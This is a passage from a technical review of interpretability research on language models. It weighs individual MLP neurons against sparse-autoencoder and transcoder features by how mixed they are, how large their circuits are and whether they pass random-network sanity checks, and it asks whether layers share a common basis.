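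If a typical neuron's channels stood for unrelated concepts of similar strength, the neuron would add several unrelated concepts every time it fired, and the 1 percent figure would be badly wrong. The experiments don't show that this is the case, because ROTATE doesn't test whether channels are related. It runs for 50 rounds however many concepts a neuron has, and each round must avoid the words that stood out before. It might therefore find separate channels for ships and tides in a neuron that represents only the sea. The removal test is also partly guaranteed to succeed, because removing a direction from a vector removes most of the support for the words that define that direction. And nothing in the copying prompt favors one channel over another, whereas the rest of the sentence would in the "Paris" and "sonata" example.

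High kurtosis is an imperfect sign that a neuron carries a single concept. Avrahamy and colleagues support its use with neurons that earlier researchers had identified as each promoting one concept. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers, and in OLMo-7B, higher than 95 percent. By this measure, most neurons are less focused than the clearest examples.

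Less focused need not mean mixed, however. Take a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a neuron that raises some of them equally and leaves the rest alone:

| Tokens the neuron raises | Concepts | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 names of metals | 1 | 995 |
| 10 names of metals and 10 of composers | 2 | 495 |
| 1,000 French word pieces | 1 | 5 |

The French neuron has by far the lowest kurtosis, yet it carries only one concept. A neuron that raised 20 names of metals would score the same as the one that mixes metals with composers. Kurtosis measures how many words a neuron favors, so a researcher still has to judge what those words have in common.

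ROTATE also shares the J-lens's main blind spot, since it searches for directions that stand out in the vocabulary. If neurons mix words with grammar or bookkeeping, both methods will tend to miss the mixing. The true rate could therefore be higher than either method suggests, even though one finds much less mixing than the other.

### Better descriptions without a dictionary

ROTATE's more practical result is that researchers can deal with mixed neurons without going back to dictionaries. Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write 40 texts that matched each gate channel's description and 40 that did not. They counted the description as accurate if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. In layer 18 of Llama, 71 percent of the channel descriptions passed, compared with 49 percent when they described the SAE features that aligned best with the neuron's weights in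 the same way, and 25 percent of random controls. In the other three layers, 46 to 58 percent of channel descriptions passed, again more than for SAE features.

These SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to explain individual neurons, so the comparison favors ROTATE. It shows that a dictionary is a poor tool for taking a neuron apart when the neuron's own weights are available, but not that a dictionary explains the model less well. More than half of the channel descriptions failed in both Gemma layers, so the pass rates also have plenty of room for improvement.

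Combining a neuron's channels into one description also helped most where existing descriptions are weakest. For 150 neurons in Llama, a judge model compared ROTATE's combined descriptions with those Choi and colleagues had written from the passages with the strongest activations. On passages ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the judge preferred the ROTATE descriptions 63 to 69 percent of the time. The strongest activations therefore don't show everything that makes a neuron fire. This matters less for the claim about outputs, because a neuron firing at half strength adds the same vector at half the size.

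*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the view that many neurons respond to several distinct concepts, and that single-pass descriptions capture these concepts poorly. It instead uses several cooperating AI agents to describe each neuron. These descriptions too concern inputs, so even a complete description of what activates the "John" neuron might leave out the name it adds.

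### Evidence from image models

Some of the evidence against neurons comes from computer vision, where people can look at the images that activate a unit and judge whether they belong together. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the principal components of its activations. Using two measures of how fully an explanation reflects what the network does, along with a user study, they found that neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations. They attribute this to AlexNet spreading its representations over many neurons.

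This is a problem for anyone who claims that neurons are the natural units of every network, but it is much weaker evidence about the neurons of a current language model. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that architecture contributes a good deal to the messiness of neurons in early image classifiers, and AlexNet is older still. AlexNet also has no residual stream to which each neuron adds a fixed vector that a researcher could translate into words. A person who finds a neuron's images incoherent is judging its inputs, so even a perfect replication in a language model would not show whether the neuron adds one concept at a time.

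The result gives little support to sparse autoencoders either. Unlike SAE features, principal components are at right angles to one another and never outnumber the neurons. The AlexNet result shows that a different set of directions can beat neurons, but that set need not be the one a sparse autoencoder finds.

### An experiment that would decide the point

A direct test would look for mixtures in a neuron's output vector and then check whether both parts matter at the same time. Researchers could draw neurons at random from every layer of one open model, and a second sample weighted by how much each neuron's activation affects the output. They would split each output vector with ROTATE and merge the channels that a judge considers related, without telling the judge which neuron the channels came from. They would then remove one group of channels at a time on real text and record the changes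 in next-token probabilities and in the activations of later neurons. The second measurement would help catch grammar and other content that the model uses internally but does not output.

A firing would count as mixed if two unrelated groups each accounted for, say, at least a fifth of the neuron's total effect. The threshold is arbitrary, so the researchers should fix it in advance and also report the results at several other values.

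The most important control would be to plant mixtures by replacing a neuron's output vector with the average of two unrelated neurons' vectors, then run the same audit on them. If the audit catches 80 percent of the planted mixtures and flags 1 percent of real firings, the true rate of mixtures is only slightly above 1 percent. If it catches only 10 percent of the planted mixtures and still flags 1 percent of real firings, the true rate could be 10 percent. Running the audit on random vectors would show how many concepts it reports when there are none.

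Shone and Dunlap's account predicts that real neurons will look very different from planted mixtures, in both their output vectors and their effects. If models store features in superposition across their neurons, the two should look alike. A middle result is also likely, in which output vectors contain several concepts but the context almost always makes one dominant. A neuron's label would then have to include the context, so reading the output vector once, without any input, would no longer be enough.

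The same audit should cover transcoder features from the same layers, since each feature also adds a fixed vector. If these features also turned out to be mixed about 1 percent of the time, the finding would remove an old objection to neurons but give no reason to prefer them to transcoder features.

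## How many units a computation needs

Even clearly labeled neurons are a poor unit of explanation if it takes 100,000 of them to account for one word. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features by this standard on a grammatical task and found that neurons did about as well. Superposition suggests they should do worse. If a model spreads each concept over many neurons, even a simple computation should involve a great many of them, and a good dictionary should need far fewer units.

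### Choosing between "has" and "have"

In the task, Llama-3.1-8B reads the start of a sentence and should prefer the verb that agrees with the subject, such as "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject has the opposite number, singular or plural. For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 more to test it. A neuron that matters at two token positions counts as two units.

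To test a circuit, they left its neurons alone, set all other neurons to their average activations over the dataset, and let the rest of the model run. They then compared the gap $m$ between the scores of the right and wrong verbs in three conditions:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron at its average. If their gaps are 4, 3.6 and 0 respectively, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, reverses the test by setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the other neurons alone. If the gap then drops to 0.4, completeness is 0.1. The ideal value is 0, which would mean that the other neurons cannot perform the task without the circuit.

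Faithfulness and completeness are both necessary measures because models often have backups. Suppose two neurons each carry enough information about whether the subject is plural to determine the verb form. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but its completeness would be poor because the model could still use the other neuron to produce the right verb when researchers disabled the circuit.

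Earlier circuit studies had compared dictionaries with the 4,096 entries of the MLP layer's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the 14,336 activations inside the layer, which, unlike the output, have a privileged basis. They needed circuits only about a hundredth of the size, so the usual baseline had made neurons look much worse than they were.

### Scoring neurons by their effect

How researchers pick neurons also affects how many they seem to need. Testing every neuron by ablation would take too long, so they estimate each one's effect from gradients. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can poorly predict the effect of a large one. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between two activations. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

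Arora and colleagues closed the gap with RelP, a method that needs only one backward pass, where their version of integrated gradients needed ten. RelP scores neuron $v$ as

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the sentence and $x'$ is its partner. For the gradient, RelP treats the model's attention patterns, normalization factors and gate values $\sigma(g)$ as constants. This makes most of the model linear, so the gradient stays valid over large changes.

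The gated MLP needs one more correction because it multiplies two readings. A neuron with a gate reading of 4 and an up reading of 3 has an activation of about 11.8. With $\sigma(g)$ held constant, each reading would get credit for the full 11.8, for a total of 23.6. RelP halves the gradient at this step so that the credit adds up to the activation.

With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. SAE circuits for the MLP output were about the same size. The pattern was similar in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Neurons also did well when Arora and colleagues chose the circuit without paired sentences, which matters because most real text doesn't come in pairs.

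The test favored SAEs by letting their circuits include an "error term", a single unit that contains everything the SAE fails to reconstruct at that point. A circuit can look small because an error term counts as one unit, however much unexplained computation it contains. But the test also favored neurons by leaving out transcoders, the dictionaries most like an MLP layer. Anthropic did compare transcoders with neurons in its 2025 work on attribution graphs, but it selected the neurons by how strongly they fired. Arora and colleagues point out that in that work Anthropic never tried neurons with the gradient-based method it used for transcoder features.

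Two circuits with the same number of units can also differ in how easy they are to read. In a 500-unit circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, Arora and colleagues found neurons for plural nouns in the middle layers and neurons for verb forms near the end. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires positively on plural nouns in several languages, but the automated description of its positive activations includes the phrase "qualities or categories". Another neuron's description concerns chemical production. A person would have trouble recognizing the grammar from these descriptions, so the number of units understates the work of reading the circuit.

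A circuit has many more links than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links between neurons to get above 80 percent faithfulness. Some of these links may be the kind of interference that Turner and colleagues describe. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built an automated pipeline that groups and describes the neurons.

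### Smaller circuits

Some behaviors seem to need even fewer neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies groups of nine neurons for the plural ending -s, nine for choosing between "there is" and "there are", and seven for copying text from earlier in the prompt. To find out which neurons mattered, the study tried every subset of each group (512 for a group of nine) and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal.

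It ran these tests on prompts where the whole group had already proved necessary and sufficient, and it also kept a set of "always on" neurons. Very small circuits therefore exist for some prompts, but a typical prompt may need more than nine neurons. Arora and colleagues removed 12 constantly active neurons from the circuits they traced for their case studies. Leaving such neurons out is reasonable when explaining one behavior, since they don't distinguish it from others, but the model may still need them.

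It can take even fewer neurons to change an answer than to explain it. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory post about Gemma-2-2B, reports that about five late-layer neurons sometimes flip a decision. For example, if one word scores 0.5 points higher than another, five neurons that each shift the difference by 0.11 points can reverse the choice. Hundreds of other neurons may have brought the two scores that close together.

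### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tried to reproduce Anthropic's best-known attribution graph, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku infers Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five answers.

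From these, the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They fell into six groups matching those in Anthropic's graph: "capital", "state", Texas, Dallas, one that promotes capital cities, and one that promotes "Austin". To check the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each one's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model output the capital of another state. Scaling changed the top answer for every group except "state".

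Scaling the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions. The neuron's description concerns the word "is" in statements about state capitals. A single neuron can therefore have a consistent, interpretable role in a multi-step computation.

The 23 neurons are only 9 percent of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The interventions show that these neurons matter, but not what the other 234 do. This kind of selection isn't unique to neurons, since Anthropic's researchers also grouped features by hand. The case study shows that neurons can support the same kind of explanation as transcoder features, but it doesn't measure which explanation is more complete.

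### From one choice to the whole prediction

A circuit for subject-verb agreement has to explain only the choice between two verb forms. Setting the neurons outside the circuit to their average values preserves much of what the benchmark's sentences have in common, such as that a verb comes next. Preserving the model's predictions on ordinary text takes many more neurons.

Tigges and colleagues measured this in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, a router chooses small MLPs, called "experts", for each token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations (7.8 percent) and set the others to zero, the model's loss on text rose by 2.9 percent.

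The result shows that most weak activations contribute little. But each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. According to inneratom-ai, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under this rule, counting the shared expert. That figure fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, which would make the total 832 out of 4,608. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could be removed too, the model needed 12 percent, or about 550 neurons per layer, to stay within the same loss budget.

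Even this leaves out the neurons in experts that the router did not choose. Some of the expert neurons' selectivity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The Qwen model's router depends much less on which token it receives, so this explanation may not apply to that model.

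Another experiment suggests that broad abilities are also concentrated in particular neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the expert neurons in six models by their importance to different kinds of text. Setting the 10 percent most important for code to zero reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4 percent or less. Removing the same number with the study's pruning method lowered scores by less than five points. The models rely on particular neurons for code, but 10 percent of a large model's neurons is far more than a person could examine.

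### Why the share falls while the count rises

inneratom-ai repeated the loss test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. In all four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them.

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Ratio |
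|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, approximately | 37,000 | 1,330,000 | 36 |
| Share kept per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | 0.57 |
| Neurons kept per token | 14,000 | 286,000 | 20.5 |

The total number of neurons grew 36-fold and the share kept fell by a little over two fifths, so the number kept grew about 20-fold. It would have stayed at 14,000 only if the share kept in the larger model had been about 1 percent.

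A power law roughly describes the trend between these two models. If the number of neurons kept grows as $N^{\beta}$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons, the share kept changes as $N^{\beta-1}$. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the number rises with $N$ while the share falls. The Gemma figures give $\beta \approx 0.84$, so each doubling of the neurons would raise the number kept by about 79 percent and lower the share by about 10 percent.

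The increase was smaller in other families, at about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite. These families also covered a narrower range of model sizes, so the differences don't necessarily mean that Gemma is unusual.

Part of the rise may come from how the test limits the increase in loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9 percent allows them a smaller absolute increase. A model with a loss of 3.5 is allowed an increase of about 0.10, while one with a loss of 2 is allowed only 0.058. Larger models also predict details that smaller ones miss, which presumably takes more neurons.

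The test also ranks neurons by how strongly they fire rather than by how much they affect the answer. A neuron with a strong activation and a short output vector may contribute very little. Ranking neurons by their estimated effect, as RelP does, might preserve the predictions with fewer of them, so the 286,000 neurons this method needs could be well above the minimum.

For someone trying to read a whole model, the rising count matters more than the falling share. Gemma 3 27B keeps an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, across 62 layers. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 features per token. This comparison is very loose, because those SAEs described only one point in the residual stream, and did so imperfectly. Still, dictionaries may be more compact than neurons in a way that the agreement task was too narrow to show.

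In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of each of 13 models that could reproduce its full next-word prediction. Computation was generally dense. In OLMo2-7B, 30 percent of the connections were enough to reproduce the most likely word but not the whole distribution. The number of connections needed also depended on the text, with rare words taking more and longer contexts often taking fewer.

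This doesn't contradict the neuron results, because Kervadec and colleagues counted connections between larger components. In a model with 32 attention heads, processing the 20th token involves 640 attention connections in each layer but only one for the entire MLP. Their method therefore gives almost no information about how many neurons that MLP uses. Their results do suggest that averages could mislead anyone interested in unusual text, which is the kind of text on which testingthewaters wants Goodfire's methods tested.

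### What a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary can use fewer units partly because it doesn't reproduce everything. Inserting an SAE into a model replaces the original vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which makes the model's predictions worse. Around 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated how much training compute it would take to produce a model with equally poor predictions. For most SAEs at the time, he estimated 1% to 10% of the original model's compute, or even less. The best SAE he knew of, OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, reached about 10%.

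The usual measure, "loss recovered", makes the damage look smaller than it is. One reply to Bushnaq gives an example in which the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE, and 13 with the whole vector wiped out. An increase from 2 to 3 is very large for a language model, but the SAE still scores about 90 percent because the measure compares it with a model that barely works.

These estimates are too old to describe the newest dictionaries, but the same reasoning applies to neurons. Suppose that loss falls by 5 percent each time training compute triples. The 2.9 percent rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues call modest would then equal the rise from training the model with a little over half the compute. Keeping all the neurons avoids this rise, but as Bushnaq points out, a good description also has to be much sparser than the original.

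Defenders of SAEs reply that a tool can be useful without reproducing the whole model. Another commenter in the thread agreed that the loss was real and easy to overlook, but thought researchers should judge SAEs mainly by how much they help with practical tasks. This is a good defense for someone looking for a feature that detects deception, but a weaker one for someone who wants to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, because the dangerous part could be in what the SAE fails to reproduce.

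StefanHex points out that researchers calculate explained variance, the other common measure of reconstruction, in different ways. One formula divides the total squared error by the total variance to get the unexplained share. Another calculates this ratio for each token and averages the results. If two tokens each have a squared error of 1, and their squared distances from the mean are 2 and 98, the first formula gives 2 percent unexplained variance and the second gives about 26 percent. In StefanHex's real data the two results were roughly proportional, but mixing the formulas had still produced a nonsensical comparison.

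Explaining a high share of the variance doesn't show that an SAE's features are real. StefanHex used k-means, which assigns each vector to one cluster and replaces it with the cluster's average. This explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs but less than better ones. K-means doesn't represent a vector as a sum of several concepts, so explaining this much variance is weak evidence that vectors are such sums. StefanHex considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

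### Features that split, merge or change

A dictionary's units depend on choices unrelated to the model. In a larger dictionary, one feature may split into several, as the base64 feature did when Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs. A defender can reply that this is a choice of resolution, like the scale of a map. The agreement results support this up to a point, because wider SAEs for Gemma-2-2B didn't produce circuits of a noticeably different size. Neurons split too, since Cammarata's larger image networks had more specialized ones, but this requires training a different model.

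Absorption is harder to defend. Suppose the token "lion" activates two directions at right angles, one for "starts with L" and one for the animal, each at strength 1. With separate features, the activations add up to 2. A single feature pointing between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), so the sparsity penalty favors the combined feature. The dictionary may still have a "starts with L" feature, but it won't activate on "lion".

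This exception comes from the training penalty and could mislead a researcher who uses the feature as a detector. Arora and colleagues cite both splitting and absorption as reasons to prefer neurons. A neuron's label can also have exceptions, but a researcher who finds one learns something about the model.

Dictionaries also change when researchers retrain them on the same model. For example, the late-layer transcoder features that matched no single neuron changed between runs. Some features are much more stable, and the one for Arabic script reappeared in a separately trained model. The variation may not matter for a practical detector, as long as each run contains something that works.

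Using neurons avoids this variation but doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes ambiguity in SAEs mostly to underspecification, where several dictionaries fit the same data, and ambiguity in ablation and circuit tracing mostly to overdetermination, where several parts of the model can each produce the same behavior. Two researchers could therefore find different neuron circuits for the same behavior that both pass the faithfulness test.

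### Plausible features in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The equivalent test in AI is to run an interpretability method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

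SAEs do poorly on this test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the automated scores researchers use to judge SAE features don't separate trained models from random ones. The paper suggests that a random network may largely preserve the sparse structure already in text, or may create or amplify such structure itself. Either way, a feature can have a good description without reflecting anything the model learned.

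In Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights, the features they could understand were mostly for single tokens, which is a partial defense. A score that treats single-token and abstract features as equally interpretable doesn't reflect this difference. So the result is a serious problem for the scores, but weaker evidence that features of trained models are meaningless.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and put the randomness in the SAE instead. The random baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs:

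| Test | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behavior | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also created artificial data with known features and tested four kinds of SAE on it. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. The recovery rate may be different for real activations, which may be easier or harder to separate. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data well and still miss nearly all of the right units.

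Explanations of neurons need scrutiny too. A neuron in a random network also responds more to some tokens than to others, and a capable model could probably describe some of those responses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which circuit methods also found explanations in random networks. The agreement circuits are stronger evidence than a good description because they reproduce something the trained model can do, and they did so on sentences that weren't used to choose them.

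### Putting neurons and dictionaries on equal terms

The fairest comparison is between neurons and a transcoder trained on the same MLP layers. Researchers should choose units for both with the same attribution method, replace unused units in the same way, and compare how many units each needs at the same level of damage to the model's predictions. They should also either leave the transcoder's error out of its circuit or report the error's contribution separately.

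The comparison would also need to cover many behaviors, chosen in advance. Bushnaq gives the example of a model that represents 1,000 animals as combinations of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. A circuit that recalls a fact about elephants looks simple if the units are animals, but involves all 50 attributes if the units are attributes. The reverse is true of a circuit that uses size, which looks simple in terms of attributes but has links to 1,000 animals. Someone could therefore make either set of units look better by choosing which circuit to test. To avoid this, the comparison should include ordinary text and rare words as well as clear-cut grammatical choices.

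The count should include the units and their links. Another model or person should also test each unit's description by using it to predict the unit's effects. A circuit of 50 units that nobody can describe may be less useful than one of 200 with good labels. Researchers should train each transcoder several times and run the whole procedure on a randomized copy of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomizing one block at a time or using partly trained models, which would help show where and when the apparent explanation arises.

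Training a transcoder would probably be worthwhile if it could match 200 neurons with 20 stable, well-described features, but if it needed 150 features, most researchers would do better to start with the neurons.

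## Shared directions across layers and facts spread over neurons

A circuit of 200 neurons can include neurons from every layer of a model. Their labels make a coherent list only if a vector that stands for "plural" in layer 12 still stands for "plural" in layer 25. Researchers had reasons to doubt this, and also to doubt that anyone could read a fact from a long list of neurons. These doubts about how neurons combine are the second and third objections that Shone and Dunlap set out to answer.

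### Why representations seemed to drift

Doubts that layers share coordinates first came from attempts to read the residual stream at intermediate layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens, which applies a model's final matrix directly to an intermediate vector, gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token.

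Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates the vector into the last layer's coordinates:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues trained a separate matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. These readouts were much more accurate than the logit lens's at every depth, which suggests that intermediate layers use different coordinates from the last one.

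They also compared layers without a lens, using covariance matrices, which record how much activations vary along each direction and how those variations correlate. Layers farther apart had less similar covariance matrices, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those of the layers before it.

But covariance can change even if every direction keeps its meaning. Suppose one direction stands for spelling and another for topic. In an early layer, the variances of the activations along them are 1 and 0.1, and in a late layer they are 0.1 and 1. The similarity measure that Belrose and colleagues used would give these layers a score of 0.20 out of 1, although neither direction has changed. Real models probably shift from one kind of content to another in a similar way. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that shallow layers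 capture low-level features and deeper layers capture higher-level patterns.

Another result from Belrose and colleagues supports a mild version of drift. In Pythia-12B, a translator trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger between layers with less similar covariance. Some of this transfer is expected, because neighboring layers hold almost the same vector. But if each layer had its own coordinates, the translators should have transferred badly.

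### Features that appear and disappear

Sparse autoencoders seemed to provide stronger evidence of drift. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs with 24,576 features each, trained separately on the layers of GPT-2 small. They counted a feature as passed on if its activations over 10 million tokens correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of a feature in the next layer. By this standard, a feature for panic lasted through the first six layers. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80 percent in later layers.

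The threshold is strict, and SAEs trained separately can divide the same content differently. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features were in the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They saw no sign of this and suggested that the features might have split or merged. Some new features looked like combinations of old ones. For example, a feature for Estonia in layer 2 almost never fired unless two features in layer 1 had fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names and people in legal matters.

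Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided having to match separate dictionaries by training a single SAE on the vectors from every layer. They found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, although they had expected it to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward. The active layer varied from token to token, so the same feature might fire at layer 5 for one word and layer 9 for another.

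Two details point toward a shared basis despite that result. Lawson and colleagues repeated the experiment after using tuned-lens translators to bring the layers into more similar coordinates. Features did not obviously stay active across more layers, as they should have if changing coordinates had been switching them off. A single direction was also useful at different layers for different tokens, as one would expect if directions keep their meaning. In larger models, features were active at more layers and the vectors at neighboring layers were more similar.

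Their SAE also kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer and token. A feature could therefore fall out of the top 32 because others became stronger, even though its contribution was still in the residual stream.

Ordinary addition can produce the same turnover, because the absorption problem can occur across layers as well as across words. Suppose an SAE has a "Baltic" feature pointing along (1, 0), a "law" feature along (0, 1) and a "Baltic law" feature halfway between them. Before an MLP layer, the residual stream holds (1, 0), and "Baltic" is active. The layer adds (0, 1). The SAE can rebuild the resulting (1, 1) with "Baltic law" alone, using one active feature instead of two. "Baltic law" then replaces "Baltic" among the active features, but the vector for "Baltic" is still in the residual stream and has the same meaning.

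Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that combinations of this kind are common in Pythia-160M. They looked for cases where a feature already in the residual stream and a feature written by the MLP layer together predicted a third feature after the layer. To test each case, they subtracted the MLP feature's contribution and applied the SAE again. In 38,125 cases, this changed the third feature by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88 percent of those, neither of the first two features pointed in nearly the same direction as the third, defined as a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more.

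The subtraction and the new reading happen at the same layer, so no later computation could have caused these changes. Much of the turnover that Balcells and colleagues saw could therefore come from how SAEs divide sums of vectors. The effect was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where the figure was 54 percent, though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates there.

The same result complicates interpreting neurons one at a time. If a sum of neurons' output vectors represents something different from what the individual vectors represent, then correct labels for every vector may still leave out something the rest of the model uses.

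### Dictionaries that span layers

Dictionary researchers responded to these problems by training features across several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which reads the activations of many layers into a single list of features and rebuilds every layer from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$$

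Each crosscoder feature has one activation but a separate decoder vector for every layer, so it can point in a different direction at each. The SAE that Lawson and colleagues trained allowed only one direction per feature. According to *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), the original purpose of crosscoders was to resolve superposition across layers and track features spread over them. Researchers have since also used them to compare models.

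The cross-layer transcoder behind Anthropic's attribution graphs applies the same idea to computation. If several consecutive MLP layers each strengthen the representation of "Texas", ordinary transcoders need a separate "Texas" feature for each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature that writes to all of them, which makes the graph much shorter.

Crosscoders therefore solve two problems. A concept's direction might change between layers, and many layers might contribute to the same concept. If the basis were approximately fixed across layers, only the second problem would remain. A researcher might still find twenty separate "Texas" neurons in twelve layers, but could group them by comparing their output vectors.

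### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers of the model to test whether neurons write in a fixed basis. They found that an output "keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers" and concluded that the basis is approximately fixed. The test uses output vectors that the model already has, so the result can't depend on how a dictionary divides them up.

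In general, such a transplant takes the vector that neuron $j$ contributes at its own layer and adds it after another layer $k$:

$$r^{(k)} \leftarrow r^{(k)} + h_j\,w_j$$

If layers share a basis, a vector that promotes "John" from layer 28 should still push the model towards "John" when added after layer 15, perhaps more weakly or later in the text, whereas if they shared no coordinates, its effect there would be arbitrary.

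A successful transplant is more impressive the farther the vector moves. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector written in layer 10 is still in the sum at layer 14 unless something cancels it. Moving the vector to layer 14 directly affects only layers 11 to 14, which no longer receive it. Layers 15 onward still receive the vector, but not what those four layers would have done with it. A short move forward should therefore preserve most of the effect almost automatically. Moving the vector across half the model is a harder test. So is moving it to an earlier layer, because parts of the model that never normally receive it then have to respond to it.

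A vector's size also affects how much influence it has. Lawson and colleagues found that the length of the residual stream vector grows with depth, and each layer normalizes that vector before using it. An added vector of length 2 is a tenth as long as a stream vector of length 20, but a fortieth as long as one of length 80. If a transplanted vector has little effect late in the model, it may be too small, so a researcher should try rescaling it before concluding that its meaning has changed.

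"Most layers" allows for exceptions, most likely in the earliest and last layers, where J-lens readings are also least informative. A concept that keeps the same direction through the middle layers could still need to be converted to a different direction just before the model produces a word.

### How a fixed basis fits with one matrix per layer

The J-lens would need a different matrix for each layer even if every direction kept the same meaning throughout the model, because each matrix also includes what the remaining layers do with a vector. The differences between the matrices therefore don't show that the basis changes from layer to layer.

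A model's final residual stream is the vector at layer $\ell$ plus everything that later layers add. At a single token position, if $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, then

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \sum_{k>\ell} \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of a vector that reaches the end unchanged. The sum contains the responses of later layers, and it has more terms when the starting layer is earlier.

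Suppose each layer adds 0.1 units of "Texas" for every unit of "Dallas" in the stream. With 20 layers left, one unit of "Dallas" produces 2 units of "Texas", so the J-lens ranks "Texas" above "Dallas". With five layers left, it produces only 0.5 units, so "Dallas" ranks first. The "Dallas" direction is the same in both cases, and the readouts differ because fewer layers remain in the second.

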